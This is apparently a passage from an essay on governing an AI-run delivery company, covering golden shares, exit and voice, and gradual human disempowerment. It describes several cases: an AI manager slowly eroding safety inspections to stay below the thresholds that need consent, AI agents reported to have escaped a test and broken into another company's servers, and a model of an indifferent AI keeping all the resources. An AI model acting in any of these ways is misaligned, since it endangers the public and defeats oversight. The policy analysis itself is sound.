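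A related state investor bought 1% of TikTok owner ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in April 2021, and an official named Wu Shugang joined its board (South China Morning Post, *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner ByteDance*). In January 2023 the regulator's fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, aiming to control content on its video site and web browser. The rights attached to many of these deals are still unclear.

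Their effect is even less clear. The internet regulator also sends officials to the platforms to give guidance on censorship, and it could punish a company in which it owned no shares. A platform that deletes a post may be responding to the director, the veto or the fear of a fine. The deals do show that a government can put such a share in a subsidiary. The Chinese state bought into the subsidiaries that do the work it cares about, so it didn't need votes in the parent companies.

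### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

After the U.S. Steel deal, the American government took direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Politicians and executives began to discuss government stakes in AI companies in 2026. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. By July, it was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company.

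A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The government would use its votes to get board seats and block decisions it considers harmful. The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* says few people expect the bill to pass.

Law professor Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, also favors a tax that companies pay in shares. A company could then no longer report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax office. He cites Norway's and Alaska's funds as proof that public ownership can coexist with capitalism. He also sees an advantage in giving the Treasury the same interest in the share price as other investors.

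That shared interest is a serious drawback for safety. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If stopping a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth, the public would lose over $6 billion on paper. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a vested interest whenever it considered limiting a release. A golden share worth $50 creates no such conflict, and an ordinary 5% stake brings only ordinary votes, with no power to veto a decision.

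The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation, cronyism and lost competitiveness. "Reliably" seems too strong if Norway's sovereign wealth fund counts as government ownership, though that fund spreads its money over thousands of companies and doesn't try to run them. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also opposes Sanders' bill, but Fortune (2026) reports that he blames its appeal on AI executives, who he says advertised the technology's risks without explaining its benefits. Another Fortune (2026) article raises the concern that taxpayers would be investing in hugely unprofitable companies just before those companies sell shares to the public.

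Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that market incentives have already turned the labs away from the public interest. If so, a veto would stop some of their worst decisions but would not change those incentives.

The government has also delayed an AI model without owning any of the developer. OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval (Tom's Hardware). A golden share could improve on this if it came with published grounds for a veto, deadlines for decisions and a right to challenge them in court. Without these, it would mostly give officials another basis for informal pressure.

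### A golden share for Ferrow

Ferrow may not need a new law to create a golden share. Akin's *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists* describes a Delaware judge's suggestion that a company whose charter lets the board create new kinds of stock could issue a single preferred share with special governance rights. Ferrow could issue one to a road safety agency, which would be a better holder than a minister facing an election. The share should cover both the parent company and whichever subsidiary operates the vans.

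| Act that needs consent | Notice |
|---|---|
| Check brakes less often or less thoroughly than the charter requires | 21 days |
| Change the AI manager's main goal or the limits on its authority | 21 days |
| Remove or weaken the means of switching it off | 21 days |
| Sell Ferrow or move its vans to another company | 60 days |

The charter should require nightly inspections, so that the agency has a requirement to preserve. As in Belgium, a decision would go ahead if the agency did not respond by the deadline, but here the decision would have to wait until then. Changes that make the vans safer could start at once.

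The agency could object only because of a risk of death or injury, and it would have to publish its reasons. A court could overrule it within two weeks. These limits matter because a veto can also block improvements. If sensors detected worn brakes better than mechanics do, Ferrow should be able to prove it and switch, even if the agency preferred the old system.

U.S. Steel's charter makes forbidden acts void, which works well for the sale of a factory because a court can reverse it, but wouldn't undo a collision. Ferrow therefore also needs a technical lock, such as dispatch software that won't release a van unless a mechanic has signed off on its brakes in the past 24 hours. Changing the software would require one digital key from a human director and another from the agency, and the AI manager would have neither.

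The lock could also fail and strand every van, at a cost of $2 million a day. A director should be able to override it in an emergency, which should automatically alert the agency. A signature doesn't prove that anyone looked at the brakes. Like the board and the funds, the agency therefore needs mechanics' invoices, accident claims and surprise checks of its own.

### Decisions too fast or too small to veto

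If an AI manager made 10,000 decisions a day and each needed 21 days' notice, 210,000 decisions would be waiting at any time. Almost all decisions therefore have to be exempt from the veto, and some of the exempt ones will be dangerous.

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the charter required consent only for changes of more than 10%. The AI manager could lengthen the time between inspections by 9% a month, and after eight months mechanics would check each van about every 48 hours instead of every 24, without the agency ever receiving a notice. Comparing each change with the charter's original standard, rather than with last month's practice, solves this problem.

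Fast decisions are harder to veto. The AI manager could take less than a second to cut the time it allows for every delivery in the country by five seconds. Drivers would hurry, and some would hit people. Nobody would have listed this as a safety decision, so the agency could only respond to the results. Ferrow's software could return to the last settings the agency approved whenever collisions rose well above normal.

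How well this works depends on the size of the rise. Suppose Ferrow's vans normally have 20 collisions a week, which vary by chance. If n weeks pass with x extra collisions a week, the rise becomes fairly clear, at two standard deviations, when

n × x = 2 × √(20n), or n = 80/x².

Dropping the brake inspections might cause roughly six extra collisions a week, an increase that would stand out after a little over two weeks. An increase of two a week would take 20 weeks to stand out, and 40 more people might get hurt in the meantime. The automatic reset would therefore catch big mistakes quickly, but it could take months to catch an AI manager that made the vans only slightly more dangerous.

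### Abuse, capture and lost investment

A government could misuse even a narrow veto. It might hold up the sale of Ferrow until the company opened a depot in a district the ruling party needed to win, or stopped delivering for a newspaper that criticized the president. A court can review the required written reasons, but Lutnick changed U.S. Steel's plans with just a phone call. Ferrow should have to publish every contact with officials about the share, and any threat made outside the formal procedure should count against the agency in court.

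The company may also win over the agency. BP settled the dispute over Britoil by offering jobs and research money, which were good for Scotland but had little to do with Britoil's independence. Ferrow could offer the agency's home city a new depot in exchange for consent to fewer inspections. Or its AI manager could exploit the deadlines by sending a 4,000-page notice just before a holiday. A standard two-page form would help, as long as the time limit doesn't start until Ferrow has filled it in properly.

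Investors may pay less for a company if a government can block its plans. The European Court of Justice reasoned that France's rules could put investors off. According to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*, the Commission blamed golden shares for part of Europe's slow growth, but only a few dozen companies had them, and slow growth has many other causes.

Keeping Ferrow's inspections is worth $60 million a year to society, or about $600 million if a dollar a year is worth $10 today. Ferrow is worth $5 billion, so the golden share would be worthwhile even if investors' other worries cut the company's value by almost 12% and society lost every dollar of that. But this assumes Ferrow would certainly drop the inspections without the golden share. If the chance is only one in five, society should accept a fall of at most 2.4%.

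An ordinary law requiring every delivery company to inspect its brakes would probably do the same job with less room for favoritism, and it would cover Ferrow's competitors too. A golden share is more useful for dangers that legislators can't describe in advance, such as a change in the AI manager's goal. But in those cases an agency also needs the most discretion, and courts will find it hardest to tell a sensible veto from a political one.

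## How the threat to leave strengthens or weakens voice

A government that holds a golden share in Ferrow can block a decision without threatening to leave. Most people who complain have no veto, so Ferrow's response depends on what it expects them to do if it ignores them. Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. But he also argued that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality leave first, and they are the ones who would have complained.

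### The railway that lost its critics

Hirschman got the idea that exit can weaken voice from Nigeria. In the 1960s he noticed that the state railway served its customers badly even though it was losing business to trucks, including shipments of peanuts that travelled about 800 miles to the coast. The government covered the railway's losses, so falling revenue didn't worry its managers. The customers most likely to put political pressure on the railway had already switched to trucks. Hirschman thought they would have fought for better trains if they had had no other way to move their goods.

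Albert Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for an organization that doesn't mind a little competition, because rivals take away its most troublesome customers. The customers who remain may then get worse service than they would from a monopoly that nobody could leave.

An AI manager could end up in the same position even while working hard. Suppose Ferrow tells it to reduce complaints from 1,000 shops. A hundred demanding shops complain ten times a year each, and the other 900 complain once every ten years. If the demanding shops move to a rival, Ferrow loses a tenth of the shops, but complaints fall from 1,090 a year to 90. The AI manager would therefore have a reason to waive the demanding shops' exit fees.

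### A game of complaint and departure

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a citizen and a government. The game applies equally well to an employee and a company. Before it starts, the company has taken a benefit from the employee. She can leave, complain or silently accept the loss. If she complains, the company can give the benefit back or ignore her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

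| What happens | Employee gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and gets the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the company ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the company ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The benefit is worth 1 to each side. E is what leaving is worth to her compared with staying and saying nothing, c is what she loses by complaining, and L is what the company gains by keeping her.

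Suppose Ferrow cuts a mechanic's pay by $5,000 a year. Moving to another garage would leave her $2,000 better off than staying at the new wage, even counting the trouble of changing jobs. Complaining would cost her $500 in time and stress. We can work out what she should do by starting with her last decision. If Ferrow ignores her complaint, she will leave, because she gains $2,000 by going.

Suppose Ferrow's dependence on her is high, and it earns $20,000 a year by keeping her. Ignoring her complaint would save Ferrow $5,000 but lose it the $20,000, so it restores her pay. She expects this, so she complains and ends up with $4,500, which is more than the $2,000 she would get by leaving at once.

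When Ferrow depends little on her, it earns only $3,000 by keeping her. That is less than the $5,000 it saves by ignoring her, so it would ignore a complaint. Complaining would cost her $500 and she would still leave, so she leaves without complaining.

Without the other job, she will stay whatever happens, so Ferrow can keep both her and the $5,000. It ignores her complaint even when she is worth $20,000 a year to it. A complaint in this game succeeds only if E is above 0 and L is above 1, meaning that she might leave and the company would lose more if she left than if it gave in.

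The game can also produce the same outcome as Hirschman's railway. If another garage offered her $4,700 more, she would leave at once, because the best she could get by complaining is $4,500. Ferrow would have restored her pay if she had asked. Clark and colleagues give the example of wealthy parents who could force a public school to improve but send their children to a private one instead. Complaint therefore works best for people whose alternative is good enough to make their threat to leave believable, but not so good that they leave without complaining.

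### Silence is hard to interpret

If Ferrow can predict all this, it won't cut the pay of an employee who could make it back down. In a longer version of the game, the company first decides whether to take the benefit, and it doesn't take it from anyone it needs who could credibly threaten to leave. The most powerful people therefore rarely have to complain. An employee's silence may mean that she is content, that she is powerful or that she has given up.

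For example, East Germans were mostly quiet for decades, and observers thought the regime was stable and didn't depend much on them. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and large protests followed. Clark and colleagues interpret this to mean that the regime had depended on its citizens all along but could ignore them while they had nowhere to go.

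They think Hirschman had it backwards when he wrote that people often decide whether to leave by looking at the prospects for voice. In their model, voice has prospects only because people can leave. This goes too far as a general rule, because they assume the organization did the harm on purpose, while Hirschman was mostly writing about accidents. If a bug in Ferrow's app double-charges customers, one polite message from someone who would never leave may be enough to get it fixed, since Ferrow wants to fix it too.

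The game also assumes that a protest harms the organization equally whether or not it gives in. That isn't true of a strike that ends when the company gives in, a lawsuit that the company can settle, or a vote that removes the directors. People who can't leave, such as pedestrians, can still win if they have one of these powers.

Organizations can also choose how much voice to allow. In another formal model based on Hirschman's book, by the political scientist Gehlbach, voice means taking part in setting policy. It gives members a share of what everyone gains when members stay, so leaders may suppress voice to avoid sharing that gain.

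### When nearly all of OpenAI threatened to resign

Employees have rarely used the threat to leave as effectively as OpenAI's did in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company over the weekend, until the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group.

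On Monday the employees published a letter to the board, telling the directors that their conduct showed they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Silicon Republic, 2023) and calling on them to resign. The signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had assured them there were jobs for everybody (SBS, *OpenAI is in crisis*).

About 500 OpenAI employees initially signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. The other three directors still refused to step down.

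The directors held out for about another day. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with Adam D'Angelo the only old director to keep a seat.

This fits the game well. Microsoft's offer meant the employees could leave easily, though they never had to, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. Their letter also solved the kind of coordination problem that keeps users stuck with a bad payment app, because each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

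However, the directors may not have cared about the company's value. According to the letter, they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In the game's terms, they were claiming that L was low. They may have given in because the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no say. The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the investors, who were pressing for Altman's return at the same time.

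The employees' success did not necessarily benefit anyone else. The board's job was to put the mission ahead of profit, while many employees had valuable stakes to protect. A threat to leave shows how much an organization needs the people making it, but it is not evidence that they are right.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Three employees have much less leverage than 747. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, presents both sides of the dispute.

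OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

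Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigator, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to true.

The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about the rules, as long as other employees were unsure what the rules allowed. Suppose Ferrow's mechanic thinks complaining carries a 10% chance of a bad reference, which would cost her $30,000 over her career. That adds $3,000 to the cost of complaining. She would now gain $1,500 from a successful complaint and $2,000 from leaving, so she takes the other job without telling Ferrow why.

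### What a company loses with staff who can refuse

Ferrow's mechanics can't save the brake inspections by threatening to resign, because Ferrow won't need them once it stops inspecting brakes. The drivers would have a better chance, but only until the vans drive themselves. If each driver is worth $20,000 a year to Ferrow, 2,000 of them would have to threaten to leave together to match the $40 million saving.

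Staff can also report what they see. Suppose 200 people know about the missing inspections and each has a 1% chance of telling a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If AI systems take over most of the work and only ten people know what a company is hiding, the chance that someone reveals it falls to about 10%. Companies with something to hide have always had to worry about how many people are involved, and replacing staff with AI greatly reduces that worry.

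AI systems might themselves refuse to take part in wrongdoing, or report it. Claude Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when it ran a simulated vending business. But 200 copies of one model may all miss the same problem, as with the voting agents, and the company can change their instructions or replace the model with a more compliant one. An AI that reports to outsiders could also misread an innocent invoice and accuse somebody of a crime.

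Ferrow could replace part of what it has lost by letting its AI systems report to an outside safety auditor through a channel that the AI manager can't read or close. This would help problems get noticed and reported, but it would not give Ferrow the motive to fix them that 2,000 angry drivers would.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Some researchers think this loss of leverage could spread from companies to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five coauthors, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, think and take part. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the argument at length in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and agrees with it.

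The second reason is that a government funded by taxes on wages needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn them. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies instead, it would have less reason to care what its citizens think. In the exit game, L would fall for nearly everyone at once, even if people kept all their legal rights to complain.

Each loss can make the others worse. Companies that save money by replacing people can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would slow the replacement, and AI-made media can persuade the public that the change is a good idea. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, as long as companies and governments keep choosing whatever works better than a person.

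Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a related argument in mathematical form. People and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources, and the AI doesn't care about people at all. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

- θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people.
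- x̄ is the share of resources needed to keep human workers and institutions going.
- x_h is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, x_h is 1/s.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, so people need only a fifth of them, and keeping human institutions going takes a tenth. A good deal is then possible as long as the AI can produce less than 80% of its full output alone. If it can produce 90% alone, a good deal isn't possible, because the AI would do better by keeping everything.

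People might still get a fair share by threatening to cause damage. If the AI needs nothing from them, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Being able to destroy 30 units would pass that threshold for an AI that could produce 100 units, but not for one that could produce 1,000.

Once an AI manager no longer needs people, they depend on it caring about them. Even an AI that cares may not last if less caring versions keep more resources and spread faster, so somebody has to keep punishing those versions. Mohseni counts customers leaving as one kind of punishment. But this works only while the AI needs their money, so this safeguard also weakens as the AI needs people less.

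Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI will stop needing people as it becomes more capable, and accepts that new kinds of human work might keep appearing. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the bargain.

### Do the owners stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives the most common reply: even if wages disappear, the income must go to whoever owns the AI companies, and the owners are human. These owners can have their own AI systems invest the money, explain what is happening and warn them of any danger. If Ferrow's owners don't like what its AI manager does, they can replace the manager.

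*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes that AI agents act through companies. It similarly argues that people would still vote and regulate AI, and that a company's human owner would not want an AI to spend the company's assets on the AI's own projects. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that AI systems would band together against humanity and expects checks and balances to last.

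Kulveit and his coauthors answer that an owner's legal power may come to give her little actual control. British officials still act in the name of a king who has almost no say in what they do. An AI system that serves a ministry or a company may likewise serve the institution instead of the person at the top. The king is a weak example of power lost unnoticed, since English kings lost much of theirs through a civil war and a revolution. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and someone who lives entirely on her shares can't survive losing them the way someone with a salary can survive losing her savings.

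Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people could live off an AI economy by default, even if they owned all the capital at the start. Mowshowitz argues that owners who insist on making decisions themselves will be outcompeted by owners who leave them to AI systems. Suppose human approval adds 20 cents to the cost of a $5 delivery. If customers switch to a cheaper rival, Ferrow's directors must give up the approvals or let the company shrink. They can replace the AI manager at any time, but to stay competitive they would have to supervise the new one just as little.

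### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides expect most people to lose economic power if AI does nearly all the work. The notes' author predicts that power will become extremely concentrated among people who own capital or run governments and AI companies. The author thinks this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI.

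Kulveit and his coauthors disagree with the critic about whether the few people at the top could keep control. The critic thinks they could, because there are few of them, they would have truthful advisers, and nobody wants to lose everything. Kulveit and his coauthors think competition would keep forcing them to give up a little more. The two sides also mean different things by a well-aligned AI. An AI that does what its owner would want on reflection should warn her before she gives away too much, but if it only does what she asks for today, she can get what she asks for every day and still end up powerless.

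The critic's argument about the owners seems stronger. A thousand people who can each see a disaster coming have a good chance of preventing it, and some competition is easy to regulate. A city could require human approval for every delivery company on its streets, and no foreign rival could undercut them without sending vans there. This would be much harder for software that anyone can buy from another country.

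But this offers pedestrians little reassurance, since owners who stay firmly in control may still prefer to save money on brakes. The original argument is strongest when applied to employees and ordinary citizens, who never owned much and relied on being needed.

### Selling and engaging together

Large investors still have something companies want, and they can combine exit with voice. Suppose a fund owns 8% of Ferrow, worth $400 million, and asks the board to stop selling deliveries below cost. Directors who own shares will listen more carefully if the fund might sell its stake when the board refuses.

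Once the fund sells, it loses its votes and its meetings. Suppose holders of 44% of Ferrow's shares would vote to bring back the brake inspections, and the fund's 8% would raise that to 52%. If the fund sells to somebody who only wants profit, the proposal loses. A divestment campaign can do this on a larger scale. If investors with 30% of the votes care about pedestrians and half of them sell to people who don't, support falls to 15%, and Ferrow has got rid of critics the same way the Nigerian railway did.

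| The fund's approach | Deliveries below cost | No brake inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Sell without a word | May lower the price and worry the directors | Buyers gladly take the shares and the votes |
| Engage, with no ability to sell | Works if the fund's votes matter | Works if enough other investors agree |
| Engage, and sell only if that fails | Gives directors a second reason to listen | The threat to sell adds little |

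An index fund is in the middle row because it has to keep its shares. It would be powerless in the exit game, like the mechanic with no other job. But unlike the mechanic, it can vote against directors, so its complaints can still succeed.

When an organization is wasteful, an investor that can sell should usually engage first and let the board know that it might leave. When the organization harms outsiders, the investor should normally keep its shares and use its votes. If it must sell for other reasons, it could wait until after the vote or look for a buyer who would vote the same way. In cases of both waste and harm, the investor's message has to reach human directors who own shares or want to keep their seats.
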